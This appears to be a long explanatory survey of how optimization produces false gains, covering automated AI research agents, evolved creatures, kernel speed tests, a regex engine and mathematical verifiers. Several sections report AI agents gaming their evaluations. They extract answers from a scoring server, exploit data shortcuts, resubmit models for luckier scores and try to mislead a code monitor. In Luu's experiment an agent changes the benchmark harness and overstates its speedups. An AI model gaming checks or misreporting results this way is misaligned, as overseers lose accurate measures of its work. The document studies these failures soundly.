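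*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents could run any experiments they liked, share findings on a forum and send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR but no labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

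Wen and colleagues report both figures as held-out results because no model trained on the test questions and some came from other datasets. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set. The 0.97 is an in-sample score because the agents got feedback from the test set.

### From chat to mathematics, code and production

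Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' ideas to new datasets, in which the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed themselves to tune each idea's settings but not to add or remove parts. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues attributed the drop to the idea's reliance on the student's guesses before training, which are much weaker on code.

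The best idea probably contains a real mechanism, because luck on the chat test could not have produced a score of 0.94 on mathematics. The result on code suggests that the mechanism applies less broadly than one would expect from the score of 0.97.

The third test applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and human preference data. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial did not test the highest-scoring method.

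The method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It works like this:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, using clues such as its confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule to get corrected labels, and train the student on them.
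4. Repeat the correction twice, using the trained student's opinions in place of the untrained one's.

If the student's first-step predictions barely favor either answer, they provide little information for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues found that this was the problem with the production data. They suspect their prompting was at fault, because they asked only for a one-letter answer and didn't let the model reason first.

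The result could also mean that the gain was never real. The agents had developed the method on a single chat test with unlimited feedback, and a method that fits the quirks of one test should not help elsewhere. Because the result was within the noise, it can't rule out either this or a small real gain. Wen and colleagues also proposed their explanation only after seeing the result. If they are right, a better way of questioning the model should bring the gain back, but they had not yet tried one.

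Some evidence supports their explanation. They saw the weak leanings directly, and the second-best idea had failed on code for a similar reason. It seems most likely that the mechanism is real but narrow, and needs a student model with fairly strong leanings about the task. For anyone trying to improve Claude Sonnet 4, the practical result was the same as if the gain had been false.

### Exploits that nobody predicted

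The agents also found four kinds of exploit, none of which the researchers had foreseen.

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. On the programming task, agents worked out which language model had probably written each solution, and which models' solutions were more often right. This shortcut was possible because Wen and colleagues had collected solutions from many models to avoid a bias towards one model's style.

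Other agents picked lucky runs by training the same method with many random seeds, keeping the model with the best score and using it to train the next one. Agents also extracted answers from the scoring server by changing single predictions and checking whether the score changed. This resembles Gallego's attack on a reused test, which also needs only the score. Capping submissions stopped the extraction only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

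Finally, agents on the programming task ran the programs to see whether they worked. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, though it is a sensible way to judge programs elsewhere. The researchers wanted a method for learning from a weak teacher, and running the programs gave answers without using the teacher or the student.

According to Anthropic, the team detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues also tried to patch the set-up, but the agents found new exploits, so the team ran the main search on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit.

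The shortcuts in the data are the most worrying of the four because they also worked on the *out-of-distribution tests*, which use cases from a different source than the training data. These were AIME contest problems for mathematics and harder problems than those in training for programming. The most common answer was still usually right on the new problems, probably because the researchers had built both sets of cases in the same way. A held-out test can reveal that a method depends on particular cases, but not that it depends on a pattern all the cases share. This also makes the 0.94 on mathematics slightly less convincing, since a method developed on chat might benefit from the same pattern by accident.

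### Ten failures and a stricter score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a follow-up with a different design. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, one kind at a time. The ten included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

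The agents submitted trained models, and a separate program scored them on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark per failure was hidden from them entirely. Before any training, a monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied from a stronger model.

For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

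$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is $(c_1 c_2 c_3)^{1/3}$. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on the other two has an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 30% of the gap on all three gets 30% by either measure.

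Gallego's kernel harness also used a geometric mean, but of speeds, so doubling the speed on just one of three configurations still raised the score by 26%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of improvements, so a method that fails to improve one benchmark gets no credit for its gains on the others.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best hidden score for two further tests. The methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped on almost every failure in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The audits are the cleanest of the three tests because nobody had used them to select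 methods.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the humans made proposals. But the humans had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise after seeing a score, so the result is stronger evidence that repeated attempts help than that the agents had better ideas.

### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also ran a team with only one benchmark, to test whether using several had made a difference. The team targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−11.9%).

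Yet the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark hidden in the main study, so someone with only that held-out test would have judged it a complete success.

A repeat of the comparison on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team working on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On benchmarks that the teams had not optimized for, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale.

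A model can do well on such a benchmark by refusing nearly everything, so a further check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On two of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%. The biggest gains here were much more likely to be false, whereas in Gallego's kernels the size of a gain was a poor indicator of whether it was real.

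### Selection against the checks

Two longer runs showed the same pattern with a broader score. In each, a separate group of twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a single model. One model had 32 billion parameters and the other had 72 billion. The score came from Petri audits, and several checks could disqualify a method.

On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. The highest score was 48.0, but that method and every method that scored between the two made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The accepted winner also refused slightly more than the original model, right at the check's limit. On the larger model, the winner passed by a thousandth of a point on a ten-point scale. Such narrow margins are expected when methods are selected by score, because if refusing more raises the score, the best method that passes will tend to refuse as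 much as the check allows.

The main study used a looser check on general ability, comparing confidence intervals from a few hundred questions, which would catch a loss only if it exceeded about 11 to 13 points. On a test of following precise instructions, the reported methods lowered the score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues note that each drop is within its margin of error and that the check rules out only a collapse. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the safety gains probably came with a real loss of ability.

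Outright cheating was rarer than in April, or at least less successful. Another Claude model read the logs afterwards, and Chen and colleagues counted 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as involving cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor; some methods fell into more than one of these groups. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

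These figures depend on what the log reader could detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Searches without cheating can also produce inflated scores, though the problem is milder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

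In a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The 65% is an in-sample score, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing that same kind of audit. It looks much better than the half a point from April's production trial, but April's result came from a held-out evaluation.

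### An agent that rewrites itself

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that improves a research agent's code. This code controls which idea the agent tries next, what it remembers and which solution it submits. The underlying language model stays the same.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a fixed set of programming and machine-learning tasks with a fixed budget, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent proposes a rewrite of the first agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if the rewritten agent's final solutions beat the previous best on private data, which that agent never sees. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

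About a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system that selected on that score might have kept them. Some of these rewrites were probably lucky, since the grades were noisy, but the private data helped to filter out luck too.

The private grade still guided the outer loop, so it can't serve as a final test of the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents on four benchmarks not used for selection. They also measured exploitation on kernel tasks, a type of task not used in selection. The table includes an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

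| Agent | Programming contests (score) | Machine-learning contests (percentile) | Weather forecasting (skill gain) | Research code (% improvement) | Exploitation on kernels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 67.8 | 0.26 | 15.0 | 55 |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 73.0 | 0.80 | 19.7 | 39 |
| After step 85 | 1790 | 72.2 | 0.79 | 19.9 | 32 |
| Built by engineers | 1511 | 70.8 | 0.40 | 19.6 | 39 |

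For the last column, each agent tried to speed up kernels that it could time only in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as exploiting the test if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or lost more than half of its speedup there.

The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging, because nobody had asked the system to reduce exploitation. But there were only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the last step, from 39% to 32%, is a difference of three combinations. The definition also includes kernels that do not exploit the isolated test but happen to suit it better than a training run. An agent that found no speedups would have a rate of zero, so the rate alone does not show that later agents produced more useful kernels.

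Srikanth and colleagues do not claim to know which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent to prefer solutions that generalize, with a reminder that unseen data will decide the score. This could plausibly have had an effect, since a general warning had helped with most of the models that Roth and colleagues tested. The final agent also penalizes solutions whose scores are far from those of the other top candidates. This penalty looks like a less likely cause, because when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

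One rewrite also fixed a scoring program that had crashed on a whole task whenever a single test case failed. A fix like this can raise the grade without making the agent better at research, although it also makes the grade more accurate.

### Autoresearch and the speedrun

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran a simpler loop in March 2026 with autoresearch. An AI agent repeatedly changed the code that trains a small language model and kept the changes that helped. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster.

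So at least part of the gain carried over to a model from which the agent had received no feedback. The total gain could still come from only a few of the 20 changes, while the others did nothing or even slowed the training down.

A collection of changes can include harmful ones. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on a contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible, tested its results by removing one component at a time. After an especially thorough round, which also readjusted some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps because some components had been harmful. Removal tests made up about 5% of all runs.

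AI agents have also contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted four official records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit both an agent and a human. It judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow.

### How much of the lasting gain came early

In the ten main runs of the August study, the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues did not audit the methods in the order they appeared, but for two of the failures they audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores mean safer behaviour.

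| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A middling method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement on prompt injection, and the winner on deception was no better than a middling method. Scores generally rose during a run, so middling methods probably often came before the winners. That would make earlier gains more trustworthy than later ones, except for the very smallest. The worst deception method scored slightly above zero but left the model less honest than no training would have.

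Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether real improvement stopped or only slowed. The small models may also have had little room left to improve, which would make some of the flattening benign.

The self-improving agent followed a similar course. By step 47, it had made about 70% of its eventual gain on programming contests and nearly all of its gain on research code. On the other two benchmarks, the agent from step 47 did as well as the final one. The private grade continued to rise after step 47, and the system accepted two more rewrites.

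Both results fit the geometric prediction, in which proxy and target rise together before diverging, better than the idea that exploits come first. However, both systems had checks against exploits from the start, and a search without them could look quite different in its first few hours.

### Which designs went with lasting gains

In April, the agents optimized a PGR on one dataset and could query the test without limit. Their gains carried over unevenly. In August, they had to improve several benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmark for every failure. The self-improving system made its decisions on data that the agent under test never saw, and its gains carried over to tasks as distant as weather forecasting. Broader scores and hidden data may explain the difference.

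The tests differed in difficulty, though. Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to measure the same underlying failure as the visible ones. That is reasonable, but it makes success more likely than in a test that moves from chat to programming, or from a small open model to a production system. The agents in August also ran on a newer Claude model and worked on a different problem. Any of these differences could explain the better results.

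The comparison between one benchmark and several is better evidence because most of the set-up stayed the same, and it supports using several benchmarks. But the prompt-injection result comes from one team, and single runs can mislead. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, results differed less between conditions than between repeated runs of the same condition.

To establish the cause, someone would have to randomly assign many runs to one benchmark or several, and to public or private scores, then test every winner on the same new tasks. That would be expensive. Srikanth and colleagues could afford only three runs per condition when they tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. The averages were almost the same, 0.780 and 0.782, and the runs varied too much to show which condition was better.

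## Case reports from simulators, hardware and speed tests

In the runs described so far, researchers were looking for false gains from the start. More often, somebody notices a score that looks wrong, works out the cause and reports it afterwards. Such case reports can establish how a false gain came about, but not how common false gains are.

Many of the best-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program makes altered copies of a design, scores each copy with a *fitness function* and breeds from the best. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, which favours striking stories. Ordinary papers are biased in the other direction because, as the collection's organizers point out, they tend to report the final successful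 experiment and leave out bugs that the researchers fixed on the way. Because of these biases, neither source can be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Physics errors in simulated worlds

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. The flaw was in the score, which rewarded falling as well as walking, not in the simulator. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

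A repaired score can also be exploited. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and at first scored the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes rewarded motionless towers. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures now did nearly ten times as well, but watching them showed that they were long poles with a heavy head that toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

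Sims's swimming creatures, by contrast, exploited a real error in the physics. A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and Sims first used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. A weight on a spring illustrates the problem. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $h$ the length of a step and $\omega$ a number that is larger for faster vibrations. One step gives

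$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

The energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$ and should stay constant. But substituting the new values gives

$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2),$$

so each step adds a little energy from nowhere. For a slow movement with $h\omega = 0.01$, the error is one part in 10,000 per step. For a fast one with $h\omega = 0.3$, the energy doubles in about eight steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern. The method worked well for ordinary movement, and creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly shot through the water at impossible speeds.

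Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search reduced the creatures to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the creatures moved across the floor by vibrating.

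In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Because the problem was supposed to be hard and the search program had no visible bug, the simulator came under suspicion. In computer arithmetic, a number too large for its storage space can roll over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does. Solutions that braked with enormous force sometimes triggered this, so the simulator recorded a force of zero and they scored well, as if they had braked gently.

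Other exploits appeared later in a run. In one project on repairing faulty programs, perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations. One candidate had deleted the files that held the correct answers, which made the test give full marks to every candidate. In another experiment, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, which are short programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He timed each mutant in a separate test and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the survivors stopped copying when they received them.

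Some results that looked just as suspicious were sound. Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than the task seemed to need. Expecting to find a bug, the experimenters tested the solution on every possible case, and it passed them all. It needed so few rules because it also relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Antoine Cully and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot for every combination of foot use, including one in which no foot touched the ground. They assumed that this one was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

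### A circuit that worked on one chip

A test on real hardware can have the same weakness as a simulator if the hardware is too uniform. In 1996 Adrian Thompson reported evolving a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off the parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those parts influenced the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling. The gain was real for anyone who needed one working circuit in that room, but a manufacturer could not have relied on the design to work on other chips.

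Nick Jakobi and colleagues at the University of Sussex proposed a remedy for simulators in the 1990s. The designer first decides which features of the real world the robot needs, and models those with reasonable care. Everything the simulator gets wrong or leaves out then varies at random between trials, so that a robot can't score well by relying on it. As a made-up example, suppose a trick earns 10 points when the simulated floor has one exact friction value and loses 2 points otherwise. If the friction is fixed at that value, the trick earns 10 points every time. If each trial instead picks the friction at random from ten equally likely values, including that one, the trick averages $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ points, and selection removes it.

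The amount of noise in the simulator also matters. In a 1995 experiment with a small wheeled robot, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found that simulated behaviour carried over very well when the noise was about as large as in reality. Adding noise also depends on knowing what to vary. Few designers would have thought to vary stray coupling between disconnected parts of a chip. Randomly varying the weight of Feldt's aircraft would probably not have removed an overflow that any sufficiently large force could trigger.

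### Solving a simulator or standing in for the world

An accurate simulator can still mislead researchers about how well a learning method would work outside it. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that reinforcement learning researchers often confuse two goals. Some want to solve the simulator, for example to find the strongest Go player. Others use it as a stand-in for deployment, where a program learns in a single world that it can't copy or rewind, and where its mistakes have consequences.

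Running many copies of a simulator at once is a good way to solve it, but this is impossible in this kind of deployment. Vandergrift and colleagues tested PQN, a method whose published advantage is speed, on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix. With one copy of the game instead of 128, PQN learned much more slowly, and it performed worse until they changed how much data it gathered between updates.

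Tuning causes a less visible problem. The game-playing method Rainbow has 25 adjustable settings, and researchers normally try various values, keep the best and discard the other runs. At a water-treatment plant, the discarded runs would have meant weeks of bad dosing. In many papers, researchers also pause the learning periodically and score a frozen version of the program that takes no exploratory actions. This leaves out exploratory mistakes, which would count in deployment. Vandergrift and colleagues tested two common methods and found that the frozen versions scored somewhat higher than the programs did while learning.

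All of these practices are acceptable when the goal is to solve the simulator. In a test on MountainCar, a standard task of driving a weak car up a hill, a program that was restarted from random positions during the first two million steps found a better solution than one without restarts, and it kept its advantage after the restarts stopped. Restarts therefore really help with solving the simulator, though they are unavailable for the other goal.

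One objection is that everybody already knows these methods do worse in the real world. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that better algorithms may overcome difficulties such as poor sensors, but no algorithm can produce a second copy of the world. This is convincing for a single power plant but less so for a company with a hundred identical robots, which are close to parallel copies. It also doesn't apply to a controller that is fully trained in a simulator before being installed, a case the paper deliberately sets aside. How much the confusion matters therefore depends on each project's purpose, which papers do not always make clear. Dreamer's developers, for example, suggested that its abilities might help robots learn in the real world, but it learned to play Minecraft by training on 64 copies of the game.

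### Thousandfold speedups, false and real

Speed tests can be exploited through flaws in how they check correctness, although they seem harder to fool than simulators because they run the real kernel and time it with a real clock. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside users soon found a kernel that was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

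The false thousandfold speedups in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* relied on a similar gap. The harness timed each kernel repeatedly and kept the input data at the same memory address, so a kernel could recognize a repeated input by its address and return a stored answer without reading the data. The team then banned such tricks in every agent's initial instructions. If a kernel used a cache of past results that would also help in real use, the agent had to report its speed with and without the cache.

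The final version of this kernel, which runs part of a large language model, was 93 times as fast as the PyTorch version. Most of that speedup reflects how slow the PyTorch version was, since the existing kernel for the same job in FlashInfer, a specialist library, was already 47 times as fast as PyTorch. The agents' kernel was about twice as fast as FlashInfer's in the team's own tests and 1.71 times as fast in the official evaluation of a kernel-writing contest.

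The same project produced even larger speedups that were real. Another kernel returns the positions of the 2,048 highest-scoring items in a sequence. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 items, all of them qualify, so the agents' kernel lists every position without scoring anything, while the PyTorch version still scores and sorts them all. In the test cases whose longest sequence had between 1,088 and 2,048 items, the new kernel was 816 to 5,366 times as fast as the PyTorch version. Unlike a stored answer, this shortcut gives the right result for any sequence of up to 2,048 items.

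The gain depends on how long the sequences are in practice. In 69 of the 128 test cases, every sequence was short enough for the shortcut. In the other 59, the speedup was 107 to 756 times, but many of those sequences may also have been short. The typical case the team examined had one long sequence and three short ones. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the speedup when every sequence is long.

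Nobody on the team read the kernels' code, so confidence in these results rests on other evidence. The harness required every returned position to match the reference exactly, and a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, confirmed that the short cases ran only the listing step. The team could not have judged whether the speedup was real from its size, since the same project produced a false gain of 1,000 times and a real one of 5,000.

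### One engine, several false gains

Engineers tuned programs to benchmarks long before AI did. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu recalls that the computer maker Sun once found a way to speed up one program in a standard test suite twelvefold. Such tricks used to take skilled people a long time to find. To see what happens now, Luu had an AI agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, and left it to improve the engine for a month. Luu told the agent not to overfit to the benchmark but hardly supervised it.

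The agent's target was the Rust language's regex library, which is very fast. The main benchmark was a broad suite called rebar. As a held-out test, Luu used the benchmarks of ripgrep, a text-search tool. The results changed several times:

| Stage | Benchmark | Speed compared with the Rust library |
|---|---|---|
| After about a month | rebar, as the agent ran it | 1.4 times faster |
| First held-out test | ripgrep | 10 times slower, and some searches never finished |
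| After Luu told the agent about a held-out test | ripgrep | 2.4 times slower |
| With the harness corrected | rebar | 1.5 times slower |
| After a few more hours of optimization | rebar | 1.28 times faster, according to the agent |
| With more exploits removed | rebar | 1.4 times slower |
| After another night | rebar | 1.5 times faster, according to the agent |

Luu stopped checking at that point, so the last figure may be no better than the earlier ones.

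Two separate faults inflated the first result. The ripgrep test revealed that the engine was overfitted to rebar. The agent had also changed how the harness called the engine, which allowed optimizations that the real rebar does not permit. Correcting the harness turned a 1.4x lead into a 1.5x deficit, so the change had roughly doubled the engine's apparent speed. A held-out test run through the same faulty harness might not have exposed this second fault.

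One exploit from the later round resembles the shortcut in the selection kernel, since both programs skip work when they can know the answer in advance. In one benchmark, an engine had to count the occurrences of a pattern that matches the whole text, and it returned the count without reading the text. The kernel's shortcut applies to short sequences, which come up in real use. But hardly anyone needs to count a match that is always there, and the benchmark was meant to measure how fast an engine reads.

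Luu calls the numbers rough. The post was an experiment in publishing quickly, with less checking than usual, and a minute or two spent checking each of two benchmarks had found an error in both. The 2.4 figure is an overall average, and the engine was 4 times slower on the ripgrep tests that seemed to matter most. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, but the engine's apparent lead twice became a deficit on inspection, which is harder to dismiss.

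The month of work did bring real gains, with the engine beating the Rust library on some kinds of search. On the held-out tests, a version that spends several seconds compiling a pattern in advance also beat the library when the same search ran many times and compile time was not counted. That version would suit someone who repeats one search over huge amounts of text.

### Loose verifiers in mathematics

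In mathematics, an optimizer can sometimes get a perfect score by satisfying an approximate check instead of solving the problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a *verifier* scores their output. One problem, from Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A single convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it would show that the answer is no.

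A computer stores most distances only approximately, so the first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, reports in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the corners in almost the same place. Corners that nearly coincide are nearly the same distance from everything else, so they passed the check.

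The published version of the experiment divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so squeezing corners together makes the penalty very large. With this new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three equidistant neighbours, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

Tao recommends a more general fix, either calculating exactly or using interval arithmetic, which replaces each uncertain number with a range that is sure to contain it. The verifier then scores the candidate by the worst value in the range. The team applied this principle to the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments may miss it cutting through the wall between them. The team's verifier therefore counted only the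 parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time, so any remaining inaccuracy could only understate the sofa's size.

Under this stricter score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version with two turns, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the true volume at 1.84, so the stricter score slightly understates the new shape's volume, but it makes the improvement trustworthy.

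Exact checking can confirm that an object has the claimed property, but not that it is new. On a problem about sets of points in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve seemed to have made a noticeable advance. The team then discovered that the mathematicians Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction, which may have been in the model's training data. If the model recalled it, the result would be misleading evidence of the system's ability, though the construction would still be correct.

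Because the team reported on every problem it tried, its results are better evidence of frequency than a collection of anecdotes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. These figures measure real successes, though, and the team did not count how many of its verifiers AlphaEvolve had exploited.

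An exact verifier also can't check cases it isn't given. One task came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid, leaving exactly one uncovered cell in every row and column. The instructions asked for a method that works for grids of any size, but the team scored the methods only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36 or 2025. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for every perfect square. On other sizes, one of its programs was only sometimes optimal.

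## Re-tests and audits of reported AI results

Finding out how often reported gains survive requires checking a whole batch of results, including the dull ones. In a *re-test*, researchers measure published systems again on fresh data or under stricter conditions. This shows how much of a gain remains, but often not why the rest disappeared. In an *audit*, researchers look for cheating by reading the records behind a score, such as the commands an AI agent ran. An audit can show exactly how an agent got its score if the records contain some trace of it.

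### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed to build programs that labelled more of its test images correctly. They kept tuning their programs against the same images, which in theory can inflate the scores.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. They then used 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures to test programs from a decade of research.

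Every program did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking barely changed, and the improvements carried over in full. AlexNet, a famous early neural network, went from 56.5% on the old ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one, while the best program went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between the two was 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one. Across all the programs, the relationship was close to a straight line:

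$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in percent. A point gained on the old test was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69 points.

To work out what caused the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a program's error rate on the old test images and $L_D$ its error rate on everything the old procedure could have collected. $L_{S'}$ and $L_{D'}$ are the same quantities for the new test. Then

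$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

A program's drop in accuracy from the old images to the new ones has three parts: the effect of tuning to the old images, any difference in how the two sets were collected, and the luck of which new images came up. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for at most about one percentage point. Testing one program can't separate the other two parts, but comparing a long series of programs helps. Later programs had more years of tuning behind them, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost more accuracy than the early ones, but they lost less.

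The new pictures were probably just harder, since Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures. A program that scored 83% on the old test would have been less accurate on new photographs of this kind, but comparing scores on the old test would still usually have identified the better of two programs.

### Why reuse did so little harm

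Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a second check, because entrants see a public score throughout the contest but are ranked by a final score on separate data, used once. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

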